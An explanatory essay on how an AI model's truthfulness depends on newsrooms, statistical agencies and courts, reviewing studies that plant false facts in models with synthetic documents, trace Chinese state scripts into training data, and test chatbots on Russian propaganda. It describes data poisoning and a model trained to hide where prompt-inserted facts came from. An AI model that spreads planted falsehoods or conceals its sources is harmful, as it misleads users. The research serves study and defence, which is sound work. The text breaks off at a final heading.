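# How far an AI system's truthfulness depends on newsrooms, statistical agencies and courts

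## Honesty, truth and the institutions that supply a model's facts

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large store of writing and answers questions by producing text. Nearly everything it states about the world comes from something somebody else wrote. Much of that writing goes back to fact-producing institutions, such as newsrooms, statistical agencies, health agencies and courts, which establish and publish facts that others rely on. A model can therefore give a false answer either by misreporting what it has learned or by accurately repeating a false record.

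A model trained on a false record can repeat it faithfully. Most cakes bake at about 350°F. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 documents set in a world where the standard temperature is 450°F. Another AI model had written the documents in forms such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. After this training, Llama gave 450°F as the right temperature. The researchers did the same with 23 other false facts, and also tested the model with indirect questions. For the cake example, they asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. For most of the facts, the answers to such questions followed the false documents.

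They also tested whether the models were only pretending to believe the false facts. They told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, but this made the false answers only slightly less common. When they had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns, the retrained models often argued back. They also built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and sort true statements from false ones. For most facts, the probes classed the planted claim as true and the original one as false. By contrast, a model that had only been told to pretend kept up the pretence under plain questioning but did much worse at it when told to examine its own reasoning. As far as anyone can tell, then, the answer of 450°F was honest, although it was wrong.

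### Honesty, truthfulness and calibration

An honest speaker asserts only what it believes and does not try to mislead, while a truthful speaker says what is true. A speaker with mistaken beliefs may therefore be honest but say something false, or lie but say something true by accident. A calibrated speaker's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so if it claims to be 80 percent sure of each of a hundred statements, about eighty of them are true. Usage varies, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, uses "truthful" to mean sincerely asserting only what one believes, which is honesty in the sense used here.

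The British philosopher Bernard Williams drew a similar distinction in his last book, *Truth and Truthfulness*, between the virtues of sincerity, which is expressing what one believes, and accuracy, which is taking care over the evidence before believing it. Levine's *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities* quotes his explanation that people display such virtues in wanting to know the truth and finding it out, as well as in telling it. Sincerity is close to honesty, but accuracy does not guarantee truth, because careful people can still be wrong. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of someone in an early human society who calls out that a bear is coming, when every time it is an enemy fighter in a bear suit. The warning is false even though the caller is sincere and has been as careful as circumstances allow.

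Williams's concept of accuracy is useful here because it lets us distinguish carelessness from both lying and bad luck. A model would be honest but careless if it repeated a source in good faith despite plain grounds to doubt it.

Some writers deny that this vocabulary fits language models. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that such models have no internal mechanism for forming, holding or revising beliefs. If so, the concept of honesty doesn't apply to them, and only truthfulness does. Experimenters use a weaker definition of belief. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) say a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it believed it. This definition distinguishes the retrained cake model from a model that pretends, but it does not settle every case. One of the models that Slocum and colleagues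 retrained had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. There may be no fact about what that model believes, and therefore none about whether it is honest. An outsider can judge truthfulness without resolving these questions, which is why some proposals for regulating AI speech target truthfulness instead.

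### Two routes from outside text to an answer

Outside text reaches an answer through training data or through retrieval. In training, the developer gathers a body of text, and a procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that it predicts the text better. The trained model tends to produce statements like those in the documents, but it does not keep the documents themselves, and its statements usually carry no label showing their source. What it learned also stops at a cutoff date. In retrieval, the system runs a search when a user asks something and copies passages from the results into the prompt (the text given to the model), and the model writes its answer from them.

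A fact the model learned in training may have gone out of date, or the model may have learned a false version because it was more common in the text than the true one. If the model retrieves the fact instead, the search may miss the right page or find it after someone has altered it, or the model may misread a correct page.

Readers can also trace a falsehood more easily when it enters through the prompt than through training, because the model's answer will often point to its source. Sutradhar and Roger placed false facts in a marked field of the prompt and questioned Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the model went along with such a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. On simple questions, it used the fact without mentioning the source only 9 percent of the time. They also read the model's middle layers with a tool that translates internal activations into words, and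 found words such as "false" and "incorrect" more often than when the prompt held no inserted fact. Models given false facts through training present them as their own knowledge and even invent supporting detail.

This difference is less reliable than it looks. Models may treat a marked field in a prompt differently from a page of search results. More important, developers partly decide whether a model shows where a claim came from. Sutradhar and Roger trained the model out of this habit by fine-tuning it on documents about ten thousand false facts, with each fact placed in the prompt before its document. The model then acted on new facts in the prompt without naming their source 86 percent of the time.

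### Found, measured and constituted facts

Institutions discover only some of the facts they publish. One fact they discover is who shelled a building, which was settled when the shell landed. A reporter who interviews witnesses and examines the crater may get it right or wrong, and later evidence can show that the report was mistaken.

These institutions measure other facts, such as the unemployment rate, by an agreed method. People are out of work whether or not anyone counts them, but the rate doesn't exist until someone decides who counts as looking for work and how to sample households. Two competent agencies with different rules will publish different rates, and neither is necessarily wrong. Measured facts are also much harder for outsiders to check, since few of them can repeat a national survey.

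Institutions also constitute some facts, meaning that they make them true by deciding. A court's decision to convict someone is what makes that person convicted, so the court cannot be mistaken about the conviction. It can still be mistaken about whether the person committed the crime, which is a found fact. A model that changes "was convicted of the robbery" to "committed the robbery" has replaced a statement the court makes true with one the court can get wrong. If a higher court quashes the conviction, the first statement also goes out of date.

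All of these differ from claims that a model can check for itself. It can work out 17 × 24, directly or by running a few lines of code, without relying on anyone's word. Similarly, a program can check each step of a proof in a formal language against fixed rules, and anyone may run the check again, though someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what people take it to mean. The temperature for baking a cake falls in between, because anyone with an oven can test it but a language model cannot.

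### Relying on someone else's word

Philosophers call it testimony when one person learns something from another's say-so. The classic account of how much people depend on it is John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig begins with things he believes without having the evidence, for instance that smoking causes lung cancer, and points out that he could gather the evidence for any one of them but never for all. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If person A has evidence for a claim, and person B doesn't but has good reason to think that A has done the necessary inquiry, B may rationally believe the claim. But B's reasons concern A and not the claim itself, and B's belief adds nothing to the case for it. However long the chain of people relying on people, it has to end with someone who has the evidence.

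Experts are in this position too. Hardwig's example is a physics article with 99 authors, who measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 involving a particular type of particle. He observes that many contributors to such an article will not know how a given number in it came about. He suggests that either a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or only the group knows the result and no single physicist does.

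A language model is the last link in chains like these. Its answer about a bombardment may come from an encyclopedia entry, which relied on a news report, which relied on a witness. In the cake experiment, the chain began with a program instructed to write about an imaginary world, and nobody in the chain had baked a cake. The model could not have supplied the missing evidence however careful it was, though care might have led it to doubt the claims.

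Philosophers disagree about how much trust a speaker deserves before the hearer knows anything about them. Both sides accept that people learn from testimony; according to Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, they disagree about how and when. Reductionism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces to David Hume, holds that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionism, which goes back to Thomas Reid, holds that hearers have a right to believe what people tell them unless something counts against it.

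Each view has trouble with ordinary cases. Default trust seems to allow a reader to believe an anonymous blogger as long as the reader knows nothing against the blogger. Requiring independent grounds seems to mean that a traveller shouldn't believe a stranger's directions and a three-year-old shouldn't believe a parent. It also risks circularity, because if I ask Bill whether Alice is reliable, and Carly whether Bill is, sooner or later I will be relying on Alice again.

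These difficulties are worse for a language model. Almost any evidence it could cite for a newspaper's reliability is more text, so strict reductionism would leave it with hardly any justified beliefs outside mathematics. Default trust would lead it to believe every blog in its training data. Some philosophers take a middle position, on which young children may trust by default but adults need reasons. Similarly, a model might be allowed to trust by default during training and need reasons once it can compare records, though the analogy is loose.

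Those who think sources deserve trust by default need to explain when that trust lapses. A reason that cancels it is usually called a *defeater*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguish psychological defeaters, which are doubts the hearer has, from normative defeaters, which are doubts the hearer ought to have given the evidence. Suppose an editor admits in print that a reporter made up quotations. A subscriber who reads the admission and starts to doubt the reporter's other stories has a psychological defeater. If the subscriber feels no such doubt, there is still a normative defeater, and the subscriber is no longer justified in believing those stories. Hardwig lists defeaters that a layman can use without understanding the subject: the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, is protecting colleagues, or has given in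 to pressure from others in the field. A model could in principle apply the same list to an institution.

There is some evidence that training alone does not make models defer to sources, in the sense of adopting a statement because of who made it. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents to attribute the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, to fictional ones, or to no identifiable source. This made no difference to how firmly the models adopted the claims. How consistent the documents were with one another and how directly they stated the false fact mattered much more. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that models learn to favour sources that look trustworthy, so the question remains open.

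### A strong and a weak thesis

The claim that a model's truthfulness depends on outside institutions has a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, truthfulness belongs to the whole system of institutions, archives and search tools, and the model is only a channel. This view has a respectable precedent in Hardwig's suggestion that a scientific community knows what none of its members knows. On the weak version, a model can be truthful only if certain conditions outside it are met, at least for claims it cannot check.

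Suppose a model reproduces the record faithfully in a share *f* of its answers, a share *r* of the record is true, and unfaithful answers are always false. The share of true answers is then *f* × *r*. If *f* is 98 percent and *r* is 90 percent, about 88 percent of answers are true. Making the model perfectly faithful would raise that only to 90 percent, while raising *r* to 98 percent with the original model would raise it to about 96 percent. Calibration also depends on the record, because a model that is rightly 90 percent confident in a source becomes overconfident when the source gets worse, even if the model itself has not changed.

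The ceiling at *r* applies only when the model has a single record to rely on. If three sources each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority answer is right about 97 percent of the time. If all three copied from one agency, the majority is still right only 90 percent of the time. A model can therefore be more accurate than its sources when their errors are independent and it has some way to use that independence.

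Language models may do a little of this in training. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. He then measured what share of the probability went to the right answer, set against every wrong answer his error generator could have produced:

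share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each false answer))

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would favour the true answer in 50 percent of pairs. His model, with 86 million parameters, did so in 59.0 percent when the errors were random. When a single false rule had produced all the errors for a given type of problem, the figure was 48.8 percent, or 49.3 once he allowed for the wrong answers being slightly shorter, so the model had no preference for the truth. With four consistently false texts for each true one, it favoured the false answer in 90 percent of pairs. The contrast between random and consistent errors persisted in models of up to about 3 billion parameters. The one exception he found was a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in each problem, where the model slightly favoured the true answer. He makes no claim about commercial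 models, which are far larger.

An algebra program can instantly verify answers to these problems, but that did not help models that only learned to predict text. Being able to check a claim makes a difference when something actually checks it.

The weak thesis can be tested by changing the record, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the answers change. The cake study did this, and the answers changed. It would count against the thesis if models answered questions about found or measured facts correctly more often than by guessing when the record was false or empty. Nobody should expect that, and to that extent the weak thesis is close to trivial. It holds for people too, since someone in London can learn last month's unemployment rate in Ohio only from somebody else. The open questions are how far truthfulness falls when one of the outside conditions fails, and whether the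 model gives any sign of it.

The strong thesis is harder to defend. Taken literally, it is false, because a model that misreports what it has learned will say false things however good the record is. A more careful version is that honest and competent models differ in truthfulness only as their sources do. Finding that models of different design, from different developers, all make the same mistakes when they draw on the same record would support this version. Finding that models with the same sources differ in how often they are right, or that a model resists a false record, would count against it. Slocum and colleagues found some resistance. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, were hard to instil, and the likelihood the model gave to a false fact before training was a fairly good predictor of how well the training would work. A defender of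 the strong thesis can answer that the resistance came from older text, such as the physics books already in the training data. That seems right but incomplete, because the model still had to apply the older text to the new, and it did so when asked some questions but not others.

In the cake study, one party wrote all the new documents and made sure they agreed with one another. Outside the laboratory, false statements usually appear alongside competing accounts of the same events, and there are fewest of these where a government controls the press.

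## How state control of the press reaches a model's answers

In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers, which print them as ordinary news. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this text into training data and from there into the answers of commercial chatbots. The ideal experiment would be to train a commercial model twice, once with the state's text and once without, and compare the answers. Only the developers can do that, so the team ran six smaller studies.

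The researchers started with 530,694 articles that party and commercial newspapers had apparently printed on central instructions between 2012 and 2022. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news. They call both sets state-coordinated media.

### State-written text in the training data

Developers rarely publish their training data, so the team first searched CulturaX, a public collection of web pages like those developers use. It has about 189 million documents in Chinese. The team looked for five-word sequences that these documents shared with the state-coordinated articles, and counted a pair as a match if it scored at least 0.2 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Two research assistants checked a sample. Even among pairs just above the threshold, they judged 86 and 95 percent to involve copying, either from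 each other or from a common source.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent. The share was between 3 and 24 percent for documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, and close to the average for pages about football and the weather.

Waight and colleagues note that 1.64 percent is about 41 times the share of documents that come from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That ratio overstates the difference because it compares state text copied anywhere on the web with pages hosted on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was about 12.

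Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked all of those sites would still keep most of this material. Two of the ten sites with the most matches belonged to a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. Most matching pages shared only some passages with a state article, often because official phrases had spread across the Chinese web.

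But CulturaX is public, and commercial developers might have filtered such text out of their training data. To check, the team picked a thousand 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase, and counted a phrase as memorised if matching the original meant changing fewer than 40 percent of the characters in the model's ending. The models had memorised between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state-media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases.

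The endings of the state phrases were harder for the models to guess than those of ordinary phrases, even though official language is formulaic. In CulturaX, 6 percent of the state openings had only one ending, compared with 44 percent of the ordinary ones. The commercial models had very probably seen this text in training, but that alone doesn't show that it affected their answers.

### Training a model on the scripts

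To test for an effect, the team retrained Llama 2 13b, an early Llama model that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with up to 64,000 additional Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, without any that resembled state-coordinated text

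The team then gave each version the same brief training in following instructions, mostly in English, and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a Llama without the extra documents. After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. This figure doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were.

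Some answers changed completely. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that "China is a democratic country" whose socialist system fully reflects people's democracy. The version trained on ordinary web pages still answered yes.

Waight and colleagues found that training on scripted news made a model more pro-government than training on unscripted news from newspapers the state also controls. This is more informative than their finding that pro-government text makes a model more pro-government, which they acknowledge is unsurprising. The topics were only roughly matched, so differences in subject matter may explain part of the gap between scripted and unscripted news.

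This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training text and nothing else, so it's the only one that can establish a cause. It resembles the cake experiment, except that the documents came from a real government.

One of the paper's anonymous referees doubted that the result applied to commercial models, because Llama had been trained on a concentrated set of state text, whereas commercial models are trained on huge collections that mix such text with neutral and critical writing. The team replied that state text makes up a large share of what CulturaX contains about Chinese leaders and institutions. They also accepted that more recent training text influences a model more, and that they couldn't tell how closely their procedure resembles commercial training. The experiment shows that state text can shift a model's answers, but not how much it has shifted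 those of ChatGPT or Claude.

The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. It also spread to other languages, particularly Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some tokens (the units of text a model processes) with Chinese. English answers changed less.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If text in a language mainly affects answers in that language, commercial models should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The team tested this on GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, with questions such as whether China's National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp". They translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language. Nine research assistants then chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which was originally in Chinese.

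For questions about China, they chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3 percent of the time on average. For questions about other countries, they did so 52.8 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

The team repeated the test on more models and used a language model to judge the answers. The answer to the Chinese-language question was more favourable to China in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude 3 Opus. More capable models didn't seem to have smaller gaps. Several of them were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese.

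Questions written by researchers may not resemble what people ask. The team therefore also tested models on 822 prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The results were similar. In a sample of WildChat prompts about Chinese politics, about half were requests for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and about 30 percent were requests for information or an opinion. Some of the slant may therefore end up in documents that people write with a model's help.

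### Press freedom in 37 countries

The team then looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language, because text in such a language is more likely to reflect one country's media. They asked two OpenAI models and two Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with each country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

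Compared with answers in English, answers in a country's own language tended to be more favourable the less free its press was. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or somewhat less so.

This result is a correlation, since nobody can randomly assign countries a free or controlled press. Countries with controlled media also tend to differ in wealth, how much people publish online and what they feel safe saying. Any of these could affect the text a model learns from. Only six of the 37 countries were in the index's worst category: India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Türkiye and Vietnam.

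When the team asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, they generally didn't find the same relationship with press freedom. This rules out the explanation that certain languages simply produce more positive answers about politics. The main result also held with Spanish instead of English as the comparison language, and for three of the four models with Chinese. Differences were much smaller for questions about individual leaders, especially with Claude, which the team attributes to Claude's reluctance to discuss political figures.

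The training experiment shows how controlled media could cause the pattern, and the country comparison makes it less likely that the effect is limited to Llama or to China. Waight and colleagues say that no single study is decisive, but that state control of the media best explains the results of all six. The strength of that argument depends on how well other explanations fit the same results.

### A favourable answer may still be true

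The judges in these audits decided which answer was more favourable to the government, and nobody checked which was more accurate. The answer in Chinese might be too kind, or the one in English too harsh. An answer can also mislead while containing only true statements, for example by describing a government's achievements and leaving out its prisons.

Some of the results still bear on truthfulness. If a model says in English that China is an autocracy and denies it in Chinese, at least one of the answers is false. An audit could count these contradictions without settling which answer was right. The percentages Waight and colleagues report combine such contradictions with differences of tone, so they aren't error rates.

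The paper's supplementary material includes a smaller study with checkable answers. The team asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age in months children should receive particular vaccine doses. The questions did not name the country. National health authorities set these schedules, so the official age is a constituted fact. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, the models still gave the American age between 51 and 69 percent of the time.

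Models were more likely to give a country's own schedule when a larger share of its language's speakers lived there. The team estimated that GPT-4o would do so about 8 percent of the time if 60 percent of the speakers lived in the country, and 17 percent of the time if 98 percent did. Official text improved the answers here, assuming that someone asking in Croatian wants the Croatian schedule. Government influence on training data therefore isn't always bad for truthfulness, and its effect depends on whether the government is publishing its own decisions or describing its own conduct.

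### Other explanations for the language gap

The models may reflect public opinion, since people who write in Chinese may think better of the Chinese government than people who write in English. In the training experiment, ordinary web pages made Llama more favourable to China even after the team had removed pages that resembled state-coordinated text. But this doesn't fully separate public opinion from state control, because censors also remove criticism from ordinary websites, and years of controlled news may have shaped what people think. Scripted articles had a stronger effect, which suggests that public opinion isn't the whole explanation. In the 37-country comparison, it's much harder to tell a popular government from one that people are afraid to criticise.

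Post-training, when developers teach a model already trained on its main body of text to answer questions and follow their standards, could also matter. If most of that work is in English, a model might learn to discuss governments critically in English but fall back on its original training text in Chinese. The Llama experiment offers some support for this, since the effect shrank when the team translated the instruction training into Chinese. But uneven post-training is only a partial alternative to the team's explanation, because the slant that survives it would still have to come from the original text.

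Translation is a weaker explanation. It could have made some answers sound more positive, but the judging model compared every pair in both languages. The near-even result for questions about other countries also suggests that translation didn't generally favour the answers translated from Chinese. The choice of judge doesn't seem to matter much either. Human labels for a sample of the answers barely changed the estimates for the Chinese and English audit, and replacing Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4o as the judge of Claude's answers gave similar results in the country comparison.

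On balance, there is good evidence, especially for China, that state-controlled media affects these models. How much of the gap it accounts for is still unknown.

### The results on newer models

The team collected the answers for its audits between November 2023 and early 2025. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers explain that the companies had largely retired the tested models by the time the paper appeared. They therefore repeated the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the 37-country audit on models current in 2026.

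The main findings held. With GPT-5.5, answers in a country's own language were again more favourable to those in power where the press was less free. According to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, the team also tested newer versions of Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, and had a panel of six models judge most of the answers. The original audit used one judge for each company's models. With the panel, the result no longer depends on a single judge's preferences.

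The old and new figures aren't strictly comparable, because this time the team left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. That made little difference for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5 percent of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent. If DeepSeek mostly refused the questions most awkward for a government, its remaining answers give an incomplete picture of how it handles politics.

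The memorisation test has a similar problem. The newer models completed many more of the state phrases than the older ones. But *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the site, explains that the team gave the newer models different instructions and let them write longer responses. Those changes may account for some of the increase.

### Is such a model dishonest?

Whether a model is being dishonest when its answers differ by language depends on what it believes, which none of the six studies tested. If it has a single view of the National People's Congress but gives a softer version to people who write in Chinese, it is being dishonest with them. But it may instead have learned one account from Chinese text and another from English text, and each question may bring up the account learned in its language. Both answers could then be honest, though they can't both be true if they contradict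 each other.

The Llama experiment fits the second possibility better. A tendency to please readers would not obviously shift the model further in China's favour in Japanese than in Spanish. The difference makes more sense if the political claims carried over with the vocabulary that Japanese shares with Chinese. Commercial models have had much more post-training, though, and may behave differently.

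Researchers could test them with methods like those from the cake experiment. They could show a model its English answer, ask it in Chinese whether it agrees, and see whether it defends its Chinese answer when questioned further. They could also use probes to check whether the model represents the same claim as true in one language and false in the other.

A model could be sincere and still be careless. Its training data probably includes plenty of evidence that the Chinese government controls the press, so it should doubt claims that rest mainly on that press. But it would have trouble applying that doubt to a passage from a machinery manufacturer's website, where nothing shows that the words began as a party script. Users have the same problem. Someone reading a party newspaper can see who published it, but a chatbot may repeat the same wording without any source. Waight and colleagues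 compare this to laundering.

### What developers can change

Developers have some control over this influence even if the press doesn't become freer. The most direct option is to filter training data, but blocking official websites would miss most of the copied text. A developer would have to search for the wording itself, as the team did with CulturaX. Filtering this way could also remove accurate information, since a scripted article may correctly report who received an appointment or when a law took effect. Giving such passages less weight in training might be better than deleting them.

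A model could also work out its answer in English and then translate it. Waight and colleagues think this could remove the difference between languages, but they call that difference only a visible symptom of institutional influence. Translating from English might make answers about Chinese politics more accurate, because journalists outside China have written extensively about it in English. But it could make other answers worse. In the vaccine study, the models already gave the American schedule too often, and relying more on English text would probably add to that problem.

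Developers could also do more post-training in languages other than English, and test whether a model makes the same factual claims across languages. A model could pass that test and still be wrong, though. In the original study, DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o in 99 percent of comparisons, whether the questions were in Chinese or English. A model's answers can evidently depend on its developer's choices and the laws the developer operates under, as well as on the text available to the developer.

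A model could also tell users when what it knows about a government comes mostly from media that the government controls. But training generally doesn't preserve where claims came from, and adding source labels to the training documents may not be enough, since they made no difference in the cake study. Web search would at least provide sources, although it can turn up state propaganda too.

Finally, developers could pay for more independent journalism. State outlets often publish their articles for free, while many independent newspapers charge readers or object to AI companies using their work, so the most easily collected text overrepresents the government's side. Buying access would help where independent reporting exists. In a country like Turkmenistan, which has very little, removing the state's account might leave a model with almost nothing to learn from.

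## False news stories that few reporters have checked

In January 2025 Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Russian state media then reported that the strike had killed Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 pilot who was training Ukrainian forces. The Danish military denied having any F-16 instructor of that name, but chatbots from You.com and Meta told users that he had died. Sadeghi's *AI and Data Voids* (2025) explains that searches for the name had previously turned up only an obscure nineteenth-century Danish immigrant to the United States, so anyone who looked it up would find little except the invented story.

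Researchers at Microsoft call such a gap a data void, a topic with so little reliable material that whatever somebody has published dominates the results. Data voids occur in countries with a free press too, because reporters rarely write about events that didn't take place. Chatbots do much better on well-covered events. When NewsGuard, Sadeghi's employer, asked leading chatbots about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, all but DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity.

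### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 Moscow-based websites. They republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in several languages, and write almost nothing of their own. They published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an American Sunlight Project count reported in Axios's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

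NewsGuard argues that the network exists to influence chatbots more than human readers, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming". As evidence that Russian propagandists think this way, Sadeghi quotes one of them, John Mark Dougan, who told a meeting in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. The Ukrainian Week counts 15 claims. One was that President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform, in Ukraine.

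In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much less repetition. In April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, and three concerned claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked. The other five closely followed stories on Pravda sites, with names, figures or places too obscure for anyone to have debunked. They ran four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 answers.

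Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported the false claim. Links to the Pravda network's sites, another possible sign of its influence, appeared in 34 answers, almost all from Copilot. Only four of those answers used the link to support a false claim, although about a third of the rest presented the Pravda site as one side of conflicting reports. Fourteen of the 34 answers replied to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 to prompts modelled on Pravda stories, so none came from prompts about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when they can't find anything better, and that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of prompt.

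The two sides disagree partly about how NewsGuard counted the chatbots' answers. Sadeghi says the chatbots repeated a third of the claims as fact, while Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard grouped those answers with ones that flagged the claim as disinformation. They also object that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts or its coding rules, and that it chose obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. NewsGuard sells AI developers a product for blocking false claims, so it has an interest in the outcome, which Hardwig lists as a ground for doubt.

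But the 5 percent figure isn't reliable either. The 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, and most of the chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time, so a different choice of prompts could have changed the result a lot. The team's main inference is also open to question, because a large volume of propaganda would show up first where there was little else to find, whether or not its producers were targeting chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that this one does, because the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the topic.

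I think the two explanations are compatible. A data void explains why a false story gets into a chatbot's answer, and the network helps explain why the story is online in the first place. Neither audit shows whether Pravda articles changed the models during training, because a link in an answer shows only that the chatbot found the page by searching. To test for an effect of training, researchers would have to turn search off, or check for memorised text as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese party scripts.

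Some developers are acting on the worry anyway. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers remove websites sanctioned under EU law and the Pravda network from its training data. Sadeghi thinks blocking the sites is not enough, since new ones keep appearing. When NewsGuard repeated its audit in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but repeated the same stories from other Russian propaganda sites. Alyukov and colleagues would rather support reliable reporting on neglected topics and have search engines warn users when a query falls in a data void.

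A false story may get into AI answers without thousands of articles behind it. The British think tank Demos took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that the founder of Russia's Wagner paramilitary force set up. One claim was that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. Demos asked five models about the claims in English, French and German. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) that 52 percent of the answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way, 16.6 percent treated them as a legitimate part of the debate or endorsed them, and 30.9 percent discussed the topic without mentioning that the outlet was under sanctions. OpenAI replied that Demos had used a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral said Demos had tested its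 raw models without the safeguards of its finished product. The results may therefore be a poor guide to what most users see.

### Fifteen false stories and six chatbots

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a July 2026 test of the chatbots that ordinary people use. The American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard on 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one like "did this happen?" and one that assumed the story was true, like "why did this happen?" NewsGuard put the 30 questions, in English, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

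NPR compared each answer with NewsGuard's own fact checks and asked three things about it:

- Did it begin with an accurate yes or no, or by challenging the false premise?
- Did it accurately analyse the premise or the sources at any point?
- Did it reach the right conclusion?

NPR classed an answer as a debunk if it got three yeses and as a complete failure if it got three noes. It called a mix of the two muddled and counted that as a kind of failure too. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For instance, all six rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled.

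NPR also ran the questions through four search engines. A page of results failed if its only relevant links repeated the false story uncritically. To make the comparison fair, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the story at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries that some search engines put above their results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

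Google objected that many of the "failed" responses included useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and not representative of normal use. Google is right about the questions, so the results don't measure the share of everyday answers that are false. But data voids occur with rare questions, so a test of common ones would miss the problem. How much the added context helps depends on how people read. When asked about a false report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than nothing but doesn't excuse the paragraphs of disinformation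 above it.

The test could include only stories that NewsGuard had already noticed and checked, a limitation that neither Google nor NPR mentions. The deepest data voids contain false stories that no fact-checker has come across, and no test of this kind can measure how chatbots handle them.

### Why the results don't show a trend

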